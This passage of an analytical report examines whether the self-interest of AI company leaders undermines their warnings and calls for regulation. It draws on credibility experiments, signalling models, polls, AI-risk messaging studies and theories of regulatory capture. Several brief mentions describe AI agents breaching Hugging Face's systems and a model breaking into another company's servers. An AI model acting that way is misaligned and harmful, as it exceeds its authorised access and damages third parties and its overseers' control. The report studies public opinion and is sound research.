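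Sacks, who suspects regulatory capture, would put Amodei in the second row of the table. Someone who thinks Anthropic is risking its own revenue would put him in the third. If both started at 30%, Sacks would end at 39% and the other person at 91% after hearing the same words from Amodei. Both would have followed Bayes' rule correctly, and hearing more of the same words would not make them agree.

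Many listeners do not know which row is right. Suppose the senator thinks the company is equally likely to gain or lose, whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a call is then the average of the two rows: 70% if the rule is justified and 31% if it is not. The ratio of the two is about 2.3, which raises the senator's belief to 49%.

That is well below 65%, the midpoint between 39% and 91%, because the call is also evidence about the motive. Companies that gain from a rule ask for it far more often than companies that lose from it. The executive's interests are unclear in this example, so his call should make the senator more suspicious of him, raising the probability that his company gains to about 81%.

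Whether a company gains from regulation can also depend on the rule. A large company might gain from an expensive licence that every developer needs and lose from strict liability for harm. If Congress seems likely to pass some law anyway, a company that would prefer none may still benefit from asking for a mild one. Costly signals, meaning acts that an insincere company would be unwilling to take, can help listeners judge whether a company is sincere.

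### Experiments on speakers and their motives

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how readers respond to trusted and distrusted sources by giving Yale students identical articles under different names. The articles covered four topics: whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each topic had one article for and one against, and each article appeared under a trusted name for some students and a distrusted name for others. The submarine articles carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated as trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated as trustworthy.

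The students first answered questions about these topics in what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later Hovland came to their class as a guest lecturer, gave out the articles, and then tested the students' opinions and memory of the facts. Four weeks later the students took the same test without warning. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

The articles produced a net opinion change of 23.0% under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. Net change is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss summed up the reaction to a distrusted writer as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

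The effect varied widely by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda*'s none, but a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine on the future of cinemas. Students' existing opinions also mattered. Among those who already agreed with an article, 72% thought a trusted author had justified the conclusion, compared with 50% of those who disagreed or did not know. For a distrusted author, the figures were 51% and 37%. Agreeing with an article raised this percentage about as much as trusting its author did.

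After four weeks, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net effect had fallen to about 12%, while that of the distrusted sources had risen to about 14%. Psychologists call this delayed gain a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their source. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, though only under certain conditions.

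The same may not hold for Amodei's warnings. Hovland and Weiss chose sources who could plausibly have argued either side, and they noted that people may not forget the source when they closely associate a speaker with a position. A news reader who thinks of slowing AI development is likely to think of Amodei too.

No group in the experiment read the articles without a named source, so the gap could come from trusted names adding to the articles' effect or from distrusted names reducing it. The experiment also tested general trustworthiness, not self-interest. The students distrusted *Pravda* regardless of what it stood to gain from an article about submarines.

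*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) tested how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion. Some participants read a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Others read the same arguments from a respected official. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for leniency, but about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts. Readers had no reason to respect him, but they could see that stricter courts would hurt people like him. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, uses the experiment to illustrate why people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

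*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) distinguishes two reasons a listener might doubt a speaker. The speaker may have a one-sided view because of his background (knowledge bias), or he may know better but say what his audience wants to hear (reporting bias). In the study, participants learned something about a speaker's background or audience that led them to expect a certain position, then read a speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech persuaded them more when they had expected the opposite position.

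Both biases can affect AI executives. An executive who privately doubts the danger but repeats the warning to please recruits or investors would have a reporting bias. When Baker called Amodei sincere, he cleared him of that bias, but Amodei could still have a knowledge bias if years among people who worry about AI have narrowed his view.

Expectations also depend on which of a speaker's interests the listener notices. Someone who thinks of Delangue as the victim of OpenAI's agents would expect him to want new laws, and may be impressed that he does not. But a listener who focuses on the business he runs, which is built on open models, would expect him to oppose new laws and would discount what he says.

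*Politicians and Trustworthiness* (Combs and Keller, 2010) found the same pattern in politics. Participants trusted a candidate more when he acted against his own interest, for example by praising an opponent.

Credibility does not always make a message more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reports two experiments in which a highly credible speaker was more persuasive than a less credible one in some circumstances, less persuasive in others and equally persuasive in the rest, depending on the listener's initial opinion. The paper explains this by the thoughts that a message prompts in the listener. Someone who already agrees may feel less need to think of supporting arguments when the speaker is highly credible, and more need when the speaker is less credible.

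If so, a speaker's credibility matters more among people who are undecided or opposed than among the many Americans who already favoured a slowdown. More recent studies test these ideas on warnings about AI, using real names from the debate.

### When biased advice is still useful

Economists have asked how much a listener can learn from a biased expert who can make any claim without penalty, when the listener has no way to check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard answer. In its model, the expert learns the facts and sends a message to the listener, who then makes a decision that affects both. The listener knows that the expert wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does.

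The simplest version of their model fits AI regulation quite well. Suppose the danger from a new AI system lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official wants rules as strict as the danger requires, so a danger of 0.4 calls for rules of strictness 0.4. The company knows the danger but wants rules 0.1 stricter, perhaps because they would hurt its competitors more.

The company can credibly report whether the danger is "low" or "high", but not an exact number. If the official believed exact reports, the company would always add 0.1, and the official would soon learn to subtract it. In the model's most informative equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The official then sets the strictness of the rules at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for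 "low" and 0.65 for "high".

The company has no reason to lie under this arrangement. When the danger is exactly 0.3, it would like rules of 0.4, which is halfway between the mild rules (0.15) and the strict ones (0.65), so it does not care which message it sends. It prefers the mild rules when the danger is lower and the strict rules when it is higher.

Advice from a company with a stake in the rules can be useful, but it becomes vaguer as the company's interests diverge from the official's. If the company wanted rules only 0.02 stricter than the official did, it could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If it wanted them at least 0.25 stricter, nothing it said would be informative, and the official would do best to ignore it.

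"Low" is also the more precise message, because it narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. A company that would like strict rules tells listeners more when it says they are unnecessary, much as the criminal was more persuasive when he argued for strict courts.

In the model, the official knows the direction and size of the company's bias. Sacks disagrees with Amodei's defenders about both, so a real official may not know whether to adjust a company's claims up or down.

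Calvert (1985) showed in *The Value of Biased Information* that a decision-maker can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. Suppose the senator from the first example, who starts out 30% sure that the rule is justified, will vote for it only if she becomes at least 85% sure. The neutral professor cannot change her vote, because even his support raises her belief only to 77%. The executive who would lose from the rule will call for it only about 16% of the time, but when he does, her belief rises to 91% and she votes yes.

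The biased adviser is better here because the senator is hard to convince. If she needed only 70% confidence, either adviser could change her vote, and the professor would do so about twice as often. Calvert's result applies best to a decision-maker who leans strongly to one side and consults an adviser who leans the same way. So a senator who opposes regulation could learn a lot from an executive who has always opposed it too but now asks for a rule.

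### What the public thinks AI companies want

Most Americans think AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power, but most also think the companies have useful aims. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in mid-May whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said they were doing so to give themselves more power, and the same share said to replace human workers, while 71% said to make scientific and medical advances and 68% said to make tasks easier for people.

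These answers overlap, since at least 49% of adults must have said yes to both power and scientific progress. Many people therefore accept that someone can have a selfish motive and a useful one at the same time. An executive could likewise, in principle, want both safety and an advantage over competitors.

Most Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) suspected the companies of seeking power. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the companies aim to advance science (79% to 70%). Adults under 30 were less likely than older people to name either power (71%) or scientific progress (65%) as a purpose. Respondents had to answer yes or no to each purpose, so the figures include people who had never thought about the question.

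The survey asked why companies promote AI, but not why some of their leaders call for regulation. Someone who thinks a company wants power could see such a call as a surprising concession or as another way to gain power.

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of adults in the same survey thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure the appropriate use of AI. This may make companies' calls for regulation less convincing, because people who expect regulation to be weak have less reason to think that a company is risking much by asking for it.

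Quinnipiac has twice asked respondents whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests. This question comes close to measuring the conflict of interest in Crawford and Sobel's model.

| Who leads AI development | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| People who do not | 37% | 47% |
| Don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

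The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,562 adults in April 2025 and 1,397 in March 2026. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the ten-point rise in the negative answer. The positive answer was already so low that it had little room to fall, so almost all of the change came from a drop in the share of people without an opinion. By spring 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and Amodei's essay, about nine in ten people with an opinion said that AI's leaders did not represent them.

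In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to say that its leaders did not represent their interests. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 64% said the leaders did not represent their interests and 9% said they did. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 29% said the leaders did not, 1% said they did, and 69% did not know enough to say. The poll cannot establish that learning about AI makes people suspicious, since critics may simply read more about it. But it gives companies little reason to hope that a better-informed public would trust their motives.

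Democrats and independents were also more likely than Republicans to give the negative answer (54%, 54% and 35%), while 56% of Republicans said they did not know enough to say. Many Republicans were therefore still like the senator who does not know whether a company gains or loses.

People can think a speaker is honest without thinking he represents their interests. A worker who expects to lose her job to AI could believe everything Amodei says about the technology and still be sure that he does not represent her.

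### Testimony, arguments and evidence

These reasons for discounting apply to testimony, meaning claims that a listener accepts because of who makes them. Amodei's statement that he is worried by what he has seen inside Anthropic is testimony, so it is worth less if he is biased.

An argument does not depend on the speaker in the same way. If Amodei says that companies in a race will skip safety tests because tests take time, a listener can judge whether this is true by thinking about how companies behave. The reasoning would be just as good or bad if Sacks had written it. Answering it by pointing to Anthropic's share sale is a logical mistake, although the sale may be a good reason not to take Amodei's word for claims he doesn't support.

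Listeners also have much less reason to worry about a speaker's motives when others can check the evidence. OpenAI had an interest in how people understood the breach of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face confirmed the attack too, so nobody has to trust OpenAI alone to believe that it happened. OpenAI's explanation of why the models did it is harder to check, because outsiders depend much more on what the company chooses to show them.

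People differ in how much attention they pay to arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Some expected to discuss the message's topic later, and others expected to discuss a different topic. Those who expected to discuss the message's topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. The others relied more on the speaker's likability.

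Chaiken varied how likable the speaker was, not what he stood to gain, so the result should be applied to AI executives with caution. It still suggests that a legislator's aide who must defend a bill line by line will pay more attention to a company's arguments than a voter who sees a headline will. But when the aide can't follow a technical argument, or when only the company can run a test on its model, she has to take the company's word for it.

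A company's motive can matter even when its evidence is sound, because the company chooses what to publish. An AI company could release ten accurate test results and withhold the eleventh. A reader who knows which conclusion would suit the company should accept the ten results if others can verify them, and then ask what is missing. Access for outside evaluators, which Amodei wants the law to require, would reduce this problem, provided they can choose their own tests and publish what they find.

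Finally, what a company gains from a rule can be a reason to oppose the rule even if the company is completely honest. If a licence would drive smaller developers out of the market, legislators should count that as a drawback, whether or not the executive who proposed the licence had it in mind. This is close to Baker's objection. Answering it requires studying the rule's effects, whatever the company's motives.

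## Experiments on AI warnings and the people who give them

Researchers have tested the effect of what AI warnings say far more often than the effect of who gives them. In most of these studies, participants read a headline, a slogan or an argument and then answer questions about risk. The results show how much a warning alone can change people's answers, which helps in estimating how much difference a trusted or distrusted speaker could make.

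### Extinction headlines and present harms

AI ethics researchers often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines with short summaries about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

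The existential headlines made participants somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third experiment gave a weaker result, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi made that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would look true by chance at the usual threshold.

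Reading existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The best evidence that it did comes from the second experiment, where readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and in the larger third experiment they rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

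Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A congressional committee has limited time and must choose which harms to take up. The experiments are good evidence of what readers think just after seeing a few headlines, but not of how Congress or newspapers divide their time.

### Extinction, jobs and children

Warnings about extinction do badly when people have to choose between warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

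The researchers used maximum difference scaling, which forces respondents to choose between messages. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A respondent saw each message about three times on average, usually alongside different messages. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

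Messages about jobs ranked first. The three about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one slogan about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that slogan, the theme's average was neutral. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular slogan can change the ranking.

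Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test can't show this because it only compared messages with each other. Even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act, one would still have ranked last. Hoes and Gilardi used a control group and found that extinction headlines changed beliefs. Both results can be true because a warning can make people more worried about extinction and still motivate them to act less than a warning about their jobs does.

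The test also measured what people thought would move them, not what they did. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the danger to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility. A campaign about jobs could therefore win attention but produce few calls to Congress.

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and they recommend focusing on everyday harms to secure rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. In a survey that June, they had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want warnings about it to fail.

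### Arguments and estimates of the danger

Written arguments that AI threatens humanity change few people's estimates of the risk. The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one, for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again.

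In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Initial estimates were already high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. About 100 of the roughly 175 people who changed their answer raised it. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

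One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the three worst at raising their estimates, which suggests that a high rating is poor evidence that an argument has persuaded people.

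Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first poll, which listed objections under each argument, 21 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The sample is tiny, but the result matters for all research of this kind, because most experiments present a warning without a reply, while voters and legislators usually hear both.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst. People may not care what experts think, but a reader commenting on the post suggested another explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, and many participants had started with a higher figure, so it may have reassured them. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking is uncertain.

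A study of a longer event found a larger change, but its design was much weaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

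Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
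|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this pattern if people respond to new arguments, because those who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. The expert row is based on two people who changed their minds. Only one person in the sample had heard nothing about the subject.

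About 180 people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison leaves out half of them. The attendees were far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. After listening to Soares for an hour, some may also have given the answer they thought he wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors. Nobody else gave the same talk, so there is no way to separate the effect of Soares himself from the effect of his arguments.

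### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The closest American evidence on company heads comes from focus groups. The research firm Engagious tested scripts on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about it.

The first script in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified by it. Engagious reports that the new script had a sizable persuasive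 effect and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

This fits the distinction between testimony and evidence: a conservative can distrust all three executives and still accept that the breach happened.

However, Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. It does not report how many people took part, and it did not randomly assign them to a script. It also compared executives with an event rather than with other speakers, so the same conservatives might have been equally unmoved by Hinton.

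Despite the executives' weak performance, participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures in the final script include federal testing, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

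### A scientist or a journalist

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an American experiment with 2,142 adults that varied the speaker and the message separately. Participants read either no text or a short text about AI and the environment. The text described either benefits, such as more efficient buildings, or drawbacks, such as high electricity use, and its source was either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have on the environment, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group, which read no text, averaged 8.5. The table gives the change from that average.

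| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message from positive to negative moved opinion by about 50 points, while changing the speaker moved it by two points at most. The speaker made a statistically significant difference to only one of the attitudes the researchers measured, the preference for a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

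Support for environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less than beliefs did. It averaged 41.7 on a similar scale in the control group, and the negative text raised it by 5.4 points on average. The scientist's version raised it by 7.6 points, which implies about three points for the journalist's version if the two groups were similar in size. The researchers do not count the gap between the two versions as reliable, but scientists could still have a modest advantage on policy.

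Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which Hafner and colleagues tried four kinds of messenger and found that the content mattered but the messenger did not. Neither result is much evidence about Amodei. In the AI experiment, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions ultimately relied on scientists. Neither speaker had an obvious financial interest in the answer, and the subject was energy use, not loss of control.

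Being called a scientist may also add less credibility when the subject is AI safety. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. People who blame AI scientists for the danger may not welcome their advice about it, although they could also see the warnings as admissions.

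### Why people reject the extinction statement

People who reject a famous warning rarely mention the speakers' motives, at least when nobody asks about them. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a later survey, in which Rethink Priorities asked a new sample for their view and their reasons. About 330 people, or 31%, disagreed.

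Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, which was the most common reason. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought humans would keep control of AI, and the same share pointed to its benefits. Only 3% called the idea science fiction. Rethink Priorities does not list distrust of the signatories among the recurring themes.

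Many of the objections may concern the statement's wording. A person could dispute the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war because they think nuclear war is worse, and still want strict rules for AI. Respondents often brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older ones.

This is only weak evidence that motives do not matter. Rethink Priorities asked about the sentence, so respondents had little reason to think about Altman or Hassabis. The researchers also acknowledge that people do not always know why they hold an opinion. A respondent who distrusts technology executives might sincerely write that climate change is more urgent.

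### How much the speaker matters

So far, the evidence suggests that the content of an AI warning matters more than the speaker. Reversing a message about the environment moved opinion far more than replacing a scientist with a journalist, and an account of a real breach worked better with conservatives than the fears of three executives. But the environmental experiment used two very different messages and two rather similar speakers, which made the message more likely to show the larger effect. Hovland and Weiss found a large gap between speakers in 1951 partly because they chose sources as different as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*.

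The public also trusts scientists far more than AI company leaders, so an experiment comparing the two would probably find a larger effect than Brodeur and colleagues did. However, AI scientists have a poorer reputation than scientists in general, which might narrow the gap.

The speaker's credibility is likely to matter most for warnings about catastrophe, which were also the least popular in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Most people have some experience of work and children, so they can judge a warning about either without relying much on the speaker, but they have no experience of an AI system escaping human control.

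### The missing experiment

No known American or European experiment has randomly varied whether participants get the same AI warning from a company head, an academic, a former employee or a politician. None is known to have told only some participants what the speaker stands to gain financially. Claims that Amodei's support helps or hurts a bill therefore have no direct experimental evidence behind them.

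*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment with 635 adults in April 2026. Each participant looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social network Weibo that described a visible or an invisible risk of AI. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants then rated how credible the information was and how much they feared and trusted AI.

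Zhang's publication contains a data set but no analysis of which source people believed. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two sources. The listed measures do not include support for regulation, and Chinese readers may see the relationship between companies and government quite differently from Americans.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Field wanted to compare arguments and used a different text for each author, so if Russell's readers changed their minds more than Aschenbrenner's, the cause could be Russell's reputation or his reasoning.

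A better experiment would keep the words the same. Altman and Bengio both signed the 2023 extinction statement, so researchers could tell some participants that Altman signed it and others that Bengio did, without deceiving anyone. To include former employees and politicians, they would need to find or commission a warning that all four kinds of speaker were willing to sign.

Each speaker's warning would come in three versions: one with no information about money, one with a true fact suggesting that the speaker would gain financially from regulation, and one with a true fact suggesting that the speaker would lose. Four speakers and three versions make twelve groups. A thirteenth group would read the warning without a speaker's name, and a fourteenth would read nothing. Hovland and Weiss had no unnamed version, which would show whether each name helps or hurts.

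Before reading the warning, participants would state their party and their views on AI. Afterwards they would answer separate questions about whether they trust the speaker, believe the warning and support a particular rule, such as mandatory outside testing. The researchers would ask again a month later to check for a sleeper effect.

The experiment would have to be large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed per group to detect a difference in support:

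people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If the share who support the rule (p) is about half and the smallest difference worth detecting (d) is five points, each group needs 1,600 people. Fourteen groups need 22,400, about twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A version with only an executive and a professor would need eight groups and 12,800 people. Testing whether a financial interest hurts the executive more than the professor requires twice as many people per group to detect a difference of the same size, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error.

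If trust fell but support for the rule did not, that would mean people want the rule for their own reasons, as the polls on slowing AI suggest. If support fell too, advocates would have good reason to choose a different speaker. Studying legislators and their aides would require a separate experiment, since a national sample includes almost none of them.

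## Company leaders who ask for rules, and the charge of regulatory capture

Without direct experiments, people who argue about the motives of Altman and Amodei rely on economic theory and on what their companies did when legislators proposed laws. Critics make two charges against the companies. One is that they seek regulatory capture, either to hold back competitors or to head off a stricter law. The other, the marketing charge, is that they issue warnings to make their products sound powerful, which works even if no law passes.

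### How a company can gain from rules that bind it

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The state can pay subsidies, keep newcomers out or hold back rival products, so companies have good reason to lobby for its help. Economists now associate the article with regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

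*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains why such laws also attract principled supporters. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could benefit from pleasing both groups even if the two never cooperated. Yandle found the bootleggers' motive among the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who won protection through a clause on cloth in Magna Carta. He wrote that a carefully constructed regulation can reduce competition while citizens believe it serves only the public interest (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

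The investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. But the same executive can sincerely believe that rules are needed and also stand to profit from them.

Large companies usually profit from regulation through fixed costs, which are about the same for their smaller competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large, established firms can afford much more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010 also imposed high administrative costs, and many smaller banks left the market.

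Whether a large company comes out ahead depends on a simple sum:

gain from the rule = profit on customers taken from weakened competitors − own cost of compliance

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million loses half and probably closes. If the start-ups that close had $500 million in combined yearly sales, and the large developer gains a fifth of those sales and keeps half of that revenue as profit, it earns an extra $50 million, or $30 million after paying for compliance. But if the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-ups survive, and the large developer pays $20 million without gaining any of their sales.

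A company can also gain from a law that doesn't hurt start-ups. If several states are about to pass strict laws, the company may benefit greatly from a mild federal law that overrides them. A company seeking this kind of capture would ask for lenient rules that prevent anyone else from imposing stricter ones, whereas one trying to keep competitors out would ask for demanding rules that apply to many developers.

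Stigler's claim is probably too sweeping. An article in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his essay. Peltzman also defends a less absolute version, in which a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Drug testing helps large drug companies, but few people would therefore let pharmacies sell untested drugs.

### Warnings as advertising

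Companies can use warnings as advertising because a dangerous product must also be a capable one. When Amodei says that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he alarms workers, but he may also persuade employers that the software can do the work. In his September blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Rod Trent (2026) called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. He pointed out that Amodei's essay on slowing the field came within days of a researcher's alarming resignation and a company report on the misuse of its models.

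Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, traces the habit to 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than today's models, because it might cause harm. OpenAI released it nine months later.

The marketing charge is hard to test by looking at what companies say. A marketing department would presumably rather warn about a model's power than admit the company's own mistakes, but many AI incidents involve both. When a model breaks into another company's servers, for example, the incident makes the model look impressive and the company that let it happen look careless.

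If the companies intend these warnings as advertising to the general public, they have had little success. In the Veleonis survey from May, far more voters viewed OpenAI and Anthropic negatively than positively. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and investors may be attracted to a technology that governments consider important enough to fear. The charge that the warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible for those audiences, and a poll of voters cannot rule it out.

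The charge also does little to explain why company leaders would ask for specific legislation. A company that only wanted publicity could make its product sound powerful with vague warnings, and would have no reason to ask for a regulator that could stop it from selling the product.

### Altman's testimony and its sequel

The charge of capture became common after Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He called for independent audits and a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences of companies that failed to meet safety standards. Critics saw the licensing proposal as the market leader asking for a requirement that its challengers would have to meet.

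Altman told the senators that the rules should be strictest for companies like OpenAI and Google and should not burden small start-ups or open-source developers. He also said he owned no shares in OpenAI. Neither statement disproves the charge of regulatory capture, since Congress would have set the threshold for exemption and an executive can care about his company's success without owning part of it. But an exemption for small developers would have removed most of the advantage that his critics expected OpenAI to gain.

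In 2023, OpenAI also lobbied European officials to lighten some obligations in the European Union's AI Act. It later stopped asking for licensing, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By September 2026, OpenAI was again calling for mandatory national requirements.

If Altman had wanted a licence to keep out competitors, he would have had more reason to want one in 2025, when Chinese and open-weight developers had come much closer to OpenAI. His reversal is therefore some evidence against that form of capture. But it also makes it seem less likely that his 2023 request came from firm conviction. His positions followed the political mood quite closely: he favoured stricter rules when Washington was worried and looser ones when a new administration wanted speed.

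### Sacks against Anthropic

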